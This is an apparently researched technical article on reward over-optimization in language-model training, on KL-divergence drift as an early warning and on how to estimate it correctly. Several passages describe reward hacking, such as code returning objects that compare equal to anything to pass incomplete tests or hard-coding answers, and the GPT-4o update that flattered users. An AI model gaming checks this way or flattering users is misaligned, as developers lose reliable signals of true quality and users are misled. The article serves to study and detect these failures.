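# Drift from a reference language model as an early warning of over-optimization

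## Reward over-optimization and the idea of an early warning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes and making high-scoring text more likely. Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher score means better text. The score keeps rising while the quality falls, so a developer can't detect the problem from the score alone. To catch it early, the developer can monitor the model's drift, which is how far its behavior has moved from that of a saved earlier copy. Some practitioners already treat a jump in drift as an alarm, but others think drift provides too little information about what has gone wrong to serve as one.

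### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by sampling one token at a time. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has usually learned from a very large body of text and then from examples of good answers, so it can already follow instructions.

The training program then takes a prompt from a dataset and has the model write several responses, which differ because the sampling is random. A scoring rule gives each response a number, the reward. The program adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less probable. It repeats these steps with new prompts and the slightly altered model.

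GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, judges whether a reward is high by comparing it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. As Li, Woo and colleagues explain in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), the algorithm takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It strongly reinforces a response that earns 1 in a group averaging 0.25, but if every response in the group earns the same reward, it reinforces none of them. The experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) use 512 responses per step, 16 for each of 32 prompts.

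Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They also keep a reference model, a frozen copy usually made just before reinforcement learning. The training program runs the policy's responses through this copy to compute how probable each token would have been under the old weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the reference model from another stored copy, the recent version of the policy that generated the current batch. The program keeps updating that second copy but normally leaves the reference model unchanged, so researchers can measure the policy's drift from it.

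Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts two requests. One is for an explanation of opportunity cost, where many answers are acceptable and someone has to judge clarity and helpfulness. The other is for the sum of the primes below 20, which a program can check by looking for 77.

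Training raises a proxy reward, a score from a reward model or a checker that stands in for true quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that both methods lose information about true quality. A reward model reduces many people's preferences, which vary with context, to a single number. A checker that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. To estimate true quality, experimenters often use a stricter "gold" scorer that plays no part in the training.

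### Over-optimization and reward hacking

Suppose a developer trains a model to summarize news articles, using a reward model that gives higher scores to more detailed summaries. For the first 200 steps, the summaries gain facts they should have included, and readers like them more as the score rises. A few hundred steps later, the summaries are nearly as long as the articles. The score is higher still, but readers prefer the summaries from step 200, so all the training after that step was over-optimization.

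Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples of the same task. The overlong summaries would score just as well on new articles, but the score was never quite the right thing to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law in its popular wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

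Reward hacking is earning proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list, but the tests check it on only three lists. A function that returns stored answers for those three lists passes every test without sorting anything.

Over-optimization describes the course of a whole run, whereas reward hacking describes how a particular response got its reward. If hacked responses spread through the policy's output, the run becomes over-optimized. The summaries became over-optimized more gradually, without any single response that a reader would call hacked.

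Lambert says most RLVR setups need no reward model because models are robust to over-optimization in math and code. That can hold only as far as the checker is sound. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on competition problems with incomplete tests. A program could pass these tests by, for example, returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that grading by written rubrics can produce the same rise and fall.

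An imperfect proxy does not always lead to over-optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. Its values are wrong, but it still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the top-scored response cannot lower quality. Over-optimization depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the same behavior that the optimization favors. The paper also cites an analysis of methods that apply a proxy while the model is in use, without retraining it. With these methods, quality can decline from the very start, in which case no warning could come early.

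### Why task results can come late

The training reward is the easiest measure to chart, but it is the least useful for detecting over-optimization because the training aims to raise it. Human judgment is closer to true quality, but it is slow, expensive and noisy. A run of 300 steps with 512 responses per step produces more than 150,000 responses, and people can read only a small fraction of them.

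Developers usually compromise by scoring saved checkpoints on a held-out benchmark, whose tasks played no part in the training, and looking for a decline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* counts a run as hacked when the benchmark score declines while the reward-model score keeps increasing. This rule is reasonable for research, but it comes too late to be an early warning because it detects over-optimization only after the model has become worse at the benchmark tasks.

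Noise in evaluation scores adds further delay. Lambert reports that repeated runs of the same evaluation have a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point fall on GPQA could therefore easily be noise, and repeating the test often enough to be sure takes compute.

A held-out test can also have the same flaw as the reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that find shortcuts in a dataset, such as giving the most frequent answer to math questions. These shortcuts work equally well on the held-out portion, so the held-out score does not expose them.

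OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a commercial product. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial relied in part on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. No pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company blames a combination of changes and says user feedback likely amplified the problem.

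### What an early warning has to do

Drift is attractive because measuring it requires no judgment of quality. But a drift signal has to meet three requirements to count as an early warning.

An early warning must come before true quality measurably falls, and its lead time is the number of training steps between the two. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, quality peaked near step 100. An alarm at step 60 would have left about 40 steps to stop training or change the reward, while an alarm at step 140 would have come after the decline had begun.

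An early warning must also appear in most of the runs that go bad, so a striking chart from one run proves little. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when hacking will begin, and it uses a spread of possible times because repeated runs of the same recipe can develop differently. Changing the learning rate, the number of sampled responses or the curriculum of training tasks also alters how a run develops.

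Finally, an early warning must not go off in most runs where true quality suffers no harm. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because a model cannot improve without changing. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, notes that entropy, the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities, falls naturally as a policy gets better. Its training method therefore declares a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. This rule suits stalled runs, but it would miss a run where the policy is exploiting its reward, because the reward is still climbing.

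Each requirement is easy to meet on its own. A warning given at the first step of every run is always early and never misses a case of over-optimization, while never giving a warning avoids all false alarms.

The candidate signals fall into four groups:

- KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the same text; its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
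- Perplexity under the reference model is high when the policy writes text that the reference model would rarely produce.
- Repetition statistics and entropy can show the output narrowing to a few fixed patterns, and neither needs a reference model.
- Internal distance compares the activations, the numbers inside the two networks as they process the same text.

Some advance notice of hacking seems possible. Beigi and colleagues asked successive checkpoints whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. The graded answers predicted later hacking even while visible hacking was rare. However, their method measures what the model can infer about its tests, not how far it has moved from a reference.

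The strongest claim for drift as an early warning comes from a practitioner's book, Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers RLVR runs on one or a few graphics processors. Verma writes that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before an obvious break in the reward chart. The signs include falling entropy and a sudden spike in divergence from the reference model. The claim is weaker than it first appears because Verma counts the steps to a break in the reward, and in a hacked run the reward may never break. For hacking by repetition, Verma's catalog of failures places both the rise in divergence and the fall in an independent judge's score at steps 50 to 150, so it is unknown how far ahead of a drop in true quality the divergence rises, if at all.

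### Divergence as a penalty and as a gauge

Developers use divergence from the reference model in two ways that are easy to confuse. As a penalty, it is part of what the training maximizes:

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The developer sets the coefficient β, which determines how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. With β at 0.05, a change that raises the average reward by 0.2 and the divergence by 3 nats improves the objective, because the penalty grows by only 0.15. If the same change raised the divergence by 5 nats, the penalty would grow by 0.25 and the objective would fall. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 include this penalty.

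When divergence is only monitored, it does not affect the update, so the penalty coefficient β can be zero. The program computes the divergence, and a person or a script reads it. Lambert notes that researchers watch it closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. Verma suggests setting a threshold before the run starts and acting when the divergence crosses it. Li and colleagues use drift to choose between rewards. They train briefly on each reward alone and prioritize the one that moves the policy least.

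Wang and colleagues conclude that tracking divergence is insufficient for detecting misalignment during training, and they point out that severe over-optimization occurs even under strict KL constraints. This is good evidence that a KL penalty does not reliably prevent over-optimization, but it is weaker evidence against using divergence as a warning sign. The penalty holds divergence down, so a low value in a penalized run may reflect the penalty coefficient β and not the policy's health, while the same reward without a penalty might have produced an obvious rise. Their other argument, which does apply to divergence as a warning sign, is that it combines every kind of change into one number, so a simple exploit such as a flattering tone may barely move it.

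The penalty may even make divergence a less informative warning sign. Training on the objective above favors changes that raise the reward while adding little divergence, and an exploit of that kind is the hardest to detect from divergence.

Divergence from the reference model can mislead when the reference changes during training. Some recipes replace the reference with a newer copy of the policy every hundred steps or so, and Verma cautions that this changes what the divergence means. The divergence drops back to zero at each replacement, even though the policy is no closer to the model it started from.

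## Calculating how far a model has moved from its reference

To write the KL divergence as a formula, let P(y) be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt with the response y, and let Q(y) be the probability that the reference model does. The divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all responses y of P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. The log-ratio is 2.3 for a response the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model does, and −2.3 for one it writes a tenth as often. Although individual log-ratios can be negative, their average, weighted by how often the policy writes each response, is never below zero. Developers usually repeat the calculation for many prompts and average the results.

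### From single tokens to whole responses

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. The divergence of the whole response is therefore also a sum, with one term per position, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves in a lemma. Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at that position, averaged over the openings that the policy writes.

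Responses vary in length, which makes the sum awkward to write down. *Latent Memory Palace* (2026) pads every finished response with empty tokens to which both models give probability 1. The log-ratio for these tokens is zero, so they add nothing to the sum. The token that ends a response does count, so a policy that has only learned to stop later has still diverged from the reference.

Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes" or "No", followed by a period or an exclamation mark. The reference model chooses "Yes" half of the time and follows "Yes" with an exclamation mark 20% of the time. After training, the policy chooses "Yes" 90% of the time and follows "Yes" with an exclamation mark 80% of the time. After "No", both models use each mark half of the time.

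| Response | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes! | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| Yes. | 0.18 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| No! | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.61 |
| No. | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.61 |

Multiplying each log-ratio by the policy's probability and adding the results gives 1.12 nats. Calculating token by token gives the same total. The choice between "Yes" and "No" contributes 0.37 nats. The choice of mark contributes 0.83 nats after "Yes" and nothing after "No". Because the policy writes "Yes" 90% of the time, the choice of mark adds 0.75 nats on average.

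That is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own text. Forward KL swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's text. The word choice now contributes 0.51 nats. The gap in punctuation after "Yes" is still 0.83 nats, but the reference model writes "Yes" only half the time, so punctuation adds 0.42 nats. The forward KL is 0.93 nats in total.

The two directions can differ much more than this. If the policy's probability of "No" fell to 0.001, the first token's contribution to the forward KL would rise to 2.76 nats, and it would grow without limit as "No" became rarer. Its contribution to the reverse KL could never exceed 0.69 nats, because the policy would hardly ever write "No". Reverse KL becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model, which is the case Lambert describes.

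Reverse KL also takes less compute to monitor during training than forward KL, because it uses responses the policy has already generated. Forward KL needs text from the reference model. That model is frozen, so a developer can generate the text once and compute its probability under each new checkpoint.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 responses of just ten tokens. Training software instead estimates the sum from the responses it has sampled. Lambert's sample code adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens under each model, then subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's.

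This plain log-ratio, usually called k1, is unbiased, meaning it equals the true divergence on average. It is also noisy and can be negative. In the yes-or-no example, 28% of the policy's responses have a negative log-ratio because the reference model generates them more often than the policy does. If a small batch contains mostly such responses, the estimate is negative even though the true divergence is never negative.

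*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a short note that many training libraries follow, offers two less noisy alternatives. Both use the ratio r = Q(y) / P(y), where y is the sampled text. Schulman tested all three estimates on pairs of bell curves whose true divergence is known. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true divergence.

| Estimate | Formula | Bias at 0.005 nats | Spread at 0.005 nats | Bias at 0.5 nats | Spread at 0.5 nats |
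|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | none | 20 | none | 2 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | none | 1.42 | none | 1.7 |

The difference between k1 and k3 matters most early in a run, when the policy has barely moved. If the true divergence is 0.005 nats, a developer would need about 40,000 independent samples to reduce the standard error of k1 to 10% of the true value, but only about 200 for k3.

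Squaring ensures that k2 is never negative. Its average is close to the KL divergence when the two models are similar, but becomes less accurate as they move apart. For k3, Schulman adds r − 1 to the plain log-ratio. This term averages zero over the policy's text, so it introduces no bias. It tends to be large when the log-ratio is very negative, so the two partly cancel. k3 is never negative, because log r is never greater than r − 1. For the response "No.", r is 5, and k3 is 4 − 1.61 = 2.39.

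In the yes-or-no example, k1 and k3 both average the correct 1.12 nats, while k2 averages 1.59. The standard deviation is 1.39 for k1 and 0.50 for k3.

### Better estimates for language models

Bell curves are an easy test. Training a language model can reduce a response's probability from ordinary to tiny, which makes r enormous. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the effect on k3. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews, and compared it with the original model on 512 prompts. The true divergence was about 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the plain log-ratio had a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The worst samples were negative reviews, which the reference model often wrote and the trained model almost never did. In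 theory k3 is unbiased, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability.

Amini and colleagues computed r for the whole response, but training programs usually compute k3 for each token and add up the results, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). The ratio for one token is usually much less extreme than the product of hundreds of them, so this result is not a reason to reject k3 as training programs normally use it.

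Amini and colleagues propose a different improvement, called Rao-Blackwellization after a theorem in statistics. To sample a token at each position, the model already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The plain log-ratio uses only the sampled token, while the improved estimate uses every token to compute the exact divergence at that position. In the yes-or-no example, once the policy has written "Yes", the plain estimate for the next token is either 1.39 or −1.39, depending on the mark. The improved estimate, which can never be negative, is 0.83 in both cases.

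In the GPT-2 experiment, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. Amini and colleagues also used the improved estimate to compute the penalty during training, and five repeated runs with it varied less than five with the plain estimate. They then trained 18 models with each estimate, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence came from the improved one.

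They also offered a proof that their estimate is never noisier than the plain one, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Errors at different positions sometimes cancel in the plain estimate, and averaging each position separately can remove the cancellation. Still, the method reduced the variance for every pair of models in that paper's tests, which is a good reason to use it if a developer only wants to monitor drift. The case for using it in training is more mixed, since *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found no measurable benefit there.

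An estimate that works well as a gauge may work badly as a penalty, because training then depends on its gradient (how it changes as the weights change). Shah and colleagues found that k1 gives the correct gradient when the program subtracts it from the reward. If the program adds k1 directly to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), its gradient averages zero, so it does not restrain the policy, and some of their runs became unstable. Using k3 in the reward led to collapse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k2 has the correct gradient in the loss even though its value is biased, and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with k2 in its setup. A developer can still penalize one estimate and plot another.

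### Total and per-token divergence

Some programs report the total divergence of a response, and others divide it by the number of tokens. The two figures can move in opposite directions when response length changes.

Suppose responses at step 100 average 200 tokens, with a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, for a total of 10 nats. By step 300, they average 800 tokens at 0.02 nats per token, for a total of 16 nats. The policy has moved closer to the reference model per token, perhaps because it now copies out long passages that either model would continue in the same way. But responses are four times as long, so the total divergence per response has still grown.

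Shrinking responses have the opposite effect. If the 200-token responses fell to 20 tokens at 0.3 nats per token, the total would drop from 10 nats to 6 while the per-token figure rose sixfold. In one of Verma's coding runs, the outputs collapsed to about four tokens. Plotting average length next to the divergence makes such cases easy to recognize.

Nats per token can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a batch has one response of 100 tokens and 10 nats, and another of 900 tokens and 9 nats. Averaging the two responses' rates gives 0.055 nats per token, while dividing all 19 nats by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.019. A threshold chosen for one method therefore shouldn't be used with another. A per-token limit also allows a larger total in longer responses. For example, a limit of 0.05 nats per token allows 50 nats in a 1,000-token response.

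### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A total of 10 nats is hard to picture. One common yardstick is best-of-n sampling, in which the reference model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. No weights change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from ordinary ones. Researchers usually give its divergence from the reference model as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

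The formula can be derived by ranking every possible response by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n responses falls at position u with density n × u^(n−1), so the log-ratio there is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the average log-ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 6 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so even extreme selection produces a modest divergence.

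*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, after many papers had treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. However large n becomes, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the selected output is always 1. The formula fails here because the n samples contain many duplicates. It is accurate when duplicates are very unlikely. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

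A reinforcement learning run at 10 nats may have gained less reward than best-of-60,000 sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and they concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The comparison with best-of-n gives a sense of how large a nat is, but a developer cannot use it to set an alarm threshold.

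### What can corrupt the reading

All the sample estimates above require text sampled from the same policy whose probabilities the program is computing. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a k3 function, warns that with text from any other source the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. The error is easier to notice with the plain log-ratio, k1. If the text comes from another distribution E, k1 averages KL(E ‖ Q) − KL(E ‖ P), which can be negative. Noise can also make the average negative, but this effect disappears as the number of samples grows. If the average stays negative over thousands of responses, the text probably did not come from the policy.

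Sampling temperature can easily break the condition. Temperature rescales the next-token probabilities before sampling, and a value below 1 favors tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two tokens become 0.94 and 0.06. If the program applies this temperature when it scores the policy but not when it scores the reference model, it reports 0.08 nats of drift at this position even if the two models are identical. Over 500 similar positions, that adds up to 40 nats of false drift. Verma also warns that generation software can silently set the temperature to 0 when the program requests only one response per prompt. The estimate then covers only one of the possible responses to each prompt.

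The prompt template can cause a similar error. Chat models receive the user's text inside a template that marks each speaker, and a different template changes the probabilities of everything that follows. If the two models score the same response under different templates, the measured drift includes the effect of formatting as well as training. Verma recommends storing a fingerprint of the template and the tokenizer with every run, so that later changes are easy to trace.

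The calculation should exclude padding and any text the policy did not write, such as results returned by a search engine or another tool. Verma lists a bug in the training library veRL that counts the padding after a response as real text when the response never reaches its end token. This error distorts the divergence and other statistics.

If the reference model changes during training, as with the periodic replacements described earlier, the reading is too low. Adding up the readings between replacements does not recover the total drift, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small movement. In Schulman's bell-curve example, moving the center by one unit gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, and moving it by two units gives 2 nats. Two readings of 0.5, with a new reference in between, add up to only 1. The moving-average reference in *EMA Policy Gradient* follows the policy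 continuously, so the divergence can level off while the policy keeps moving at the same speed. Both problems can be fixed by keeping the original copy and measuring against it as well. Some recipes would have to add a reference model to do this. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that Moonshot's recent Kimi models were trained without any reference policy.

The responses may also come from a slightly outdated policy, since many programs generate large batches in advance. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy than under the one that generated it. Shah and colleagues warn that these weights become very noisy for long responses.

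The last source of error is the rollout engine, the fast software that generates responses for training. Some engines save memory by storing numbers less precisely. Verma tested this on Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, by storing its key-value cache (saved intermediate results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits. The divergence from the ordinary engine was 7.61 nats, against a limit of 0.05. The book calls this a "per-rollout" figure but defines the measure in nats per token. At a temperature of 0, the two versions disagreed on about 40% of tokens.

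Both versions had the same weights, so the 7.61 came entirely from the cache and is not drift from a reference model. The number is also surprisingly high. If most of the divergence came from the 40% of tokens on which the versions disagreed, those tokens would average about 19 nats each, which is large enough that the comparison itself may be faulty. It is one measurement on one model, and Verma found that a different 8-bit method, applied to the weights and activations of a larger model, produced a divergence of only 0.0055. The safest conclusion is that some engines can introduce an error far larger than the drift a developer is trying to detect.

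Two checks catch most of these faults. The first is to calculate the log-ratio before the first training step, when the policy and the reference model are identical. It should be zero for every response, and any other value means that the program is scoring the two models differently, for example with different templates or temperatures. This check can't reveal a faulty rollout engine, because identical models assign the same probabilities to any text. The second check, which can, is to compare the probabilities that the engine and the training program assign to the same tokens. Lambert reports that mismatches between these probabilities have become a more pressing problem than drift from the reference model in recent training of tool-using agents, whose responses can run to more than 20 turns.

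## How true quality rises and then falls with divergence

Even an accurate divergence reading does not show whether a policy is still improving. To learn how quality changes with divergence, researchers have deliberately trained policies for too long, scored them along the way, and plotted true quality against divergence. The curve usually rises to a peak and then falls. The experiments suggest that the peak moves when the reward model, its data or the training method changes, so developers probably can't use the same divergence threshold as an alarm in every setup.

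### Early evidence from human judges

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) plotted an early version of the curve in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several policies against the same reward model to summarize Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, although the reward model predicted otherwise. At the highest levels of optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

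In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the proxy reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that training changes the policy only slightly, so the reward grows in proportion to the change and the divergence in proportion to the square of the change. They hoped that such regularities would help researchers notice unexpected behavior during training.

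Bai and colleagues also looked for over-optimization without asking people. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two models to train the policy. Both models gave the policy similar scores early on, but later the unused model scored it lower. They caution that the two models may share some mistakes, in which case the gap between their scores understates the over-optimization.

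Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising the user to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness while under-optimizing for helpfulness. This is a problem for a drift alarm, because a policy with a single divergence reading was past the peak for harmlessness but short of it for helpfulness.

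### Measuring the fall with a gold reward model

Fitting a curve takes so many judgments that collecting them from people would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They had it score 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They set aside 10% of these synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

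They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the initial policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

Two formulas fit the gold score R well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

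The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises with d, and β describes how fast the gains shrink. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which can't be right at the very start of training. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

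The slope of R with respect to d is zero at the peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, or d = exp(α/β − 1). Squaring these values of d gives the divergence at each peak in nats.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
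| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL where the gold score returns to zero | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

The exponential makes the peak in reinforcement learning very sensitive to the coefficients. In an illustrative run with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.30, the peak is at d = 10.3, or about 106 nats. Raising β by 10%, to 0.33, lowers the peak divergence by 45%, to about 58 nats. The same change would lower it by only 17% in the best-of-n formula.

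The next table gives the gold scores that the reinforcement learning formula predicts for these two illustrative runs.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.30 | Gold score, β = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.59 | 2.34 |
| 50 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 2.40 |
| 200 | 2.90 | 1.78 |
| 400 | 2.03 | 0.23 |

At a divergence of 200 nats, the run with β = 0.30 has lost about 6% of its peak score and the run with β = 0.33 has lost 29%.

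The table also shows that the curve is flat near its peak. With β = 0.30, the gold score stays within about 6% of its maximum from 50 to 200 nats, so stopping somewhat too early or too late lowers the score only slightly. The flatness also makes the peak hard to find, because ordinary evaluation noise can hide the start of the decline.

### Why quality falls at all

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing responses with high proxy rewards then selects partly for real quality and partly for lucky noise. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never declines. (Errors that are occasionally enormous behave differently, and a later section covers them.)

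Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors on text unlike anything in its training data. Such errors could produce the overlong summaries in the earlier example, if longer summaries were always better in the training data. Gao and colleagues link these errors to β, which was smaller for larger reward models.

The best theoretical reason to monitor divergence is that the proxy reward models were trained on responses from the initial policy, so a policy far from its reference model is likely to be writing text that the reward model can't score accurately. But divergence measures only how far the policy has moved. It can't be used to tell how far the policy can move before the reward model becomes unreliable, because that depends on the reward model itself.

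### What moved the peak in these experiments

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less, but both reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence. This is the most encouraging result for a fixed limit. If it holds more widely, a developer could find a limit on a small policy, using less compute, and apply it to a larger one. However, the comparison covers only two sizes.

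Changing the reward model moved the peak. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, so policies could diverge further from the reference model before their quality declined. More training data also helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance.

Reinforcement learning also uses more KL than best-of-n, because each step builds on the last, while best-of-n only selects among responses that the reference model already writes. Gao and colleagues give two further reasons not to compare methods by KL. Some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting either the gold or the proxy score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted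 against the proxy score.

Within a single run, divergence may add little information beyond the number of training steps. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The experiments with KL penalties are better evidence that divergence is informative. A penalty slowed the drift, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. Two runs at 50 nats had similar quality even if one had taken many more steps to get there.

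In the same experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve but did not improve true quality at a given divergence. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings.

*ARMOR* (2026) found a similar limit. It resumed training from the best checkpoint of a run in which over-optimization was emerging, used that checkpoint as the new reference model, and tried KL penalties of several strengths, but training stagnated. The paper concludes that a reverse KL penalty is not enough to keep training both stable and improving.

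A developer who tracks only the proxy reward and the divergence would not see true quality peak and then fall. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly with d, as Bai and colleagues had found, while the gold score was falling. A chart of the proxy score against d may therefore show a nearly straight line before and after the gold score peaks.

### Direct alignment methods

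Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on pairs of responses that people have already compared, and the policy generates no new text during training. These methods increase the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model for the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

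In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

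The win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. In runs with weak penalties, it often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The pattern also appeared when Rafailov and colleagues used an approximation of forward KL, and in tests with a different model and dataset.

A small example from the paper shows how this can happen without a reward model to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that writes A and B equally often fits these votes perfectly, but so does one that always writes C, which nobody has rated. The training objective only constrains how likely the responses in the data are relative to each other, so the policy can shift probability to other text.

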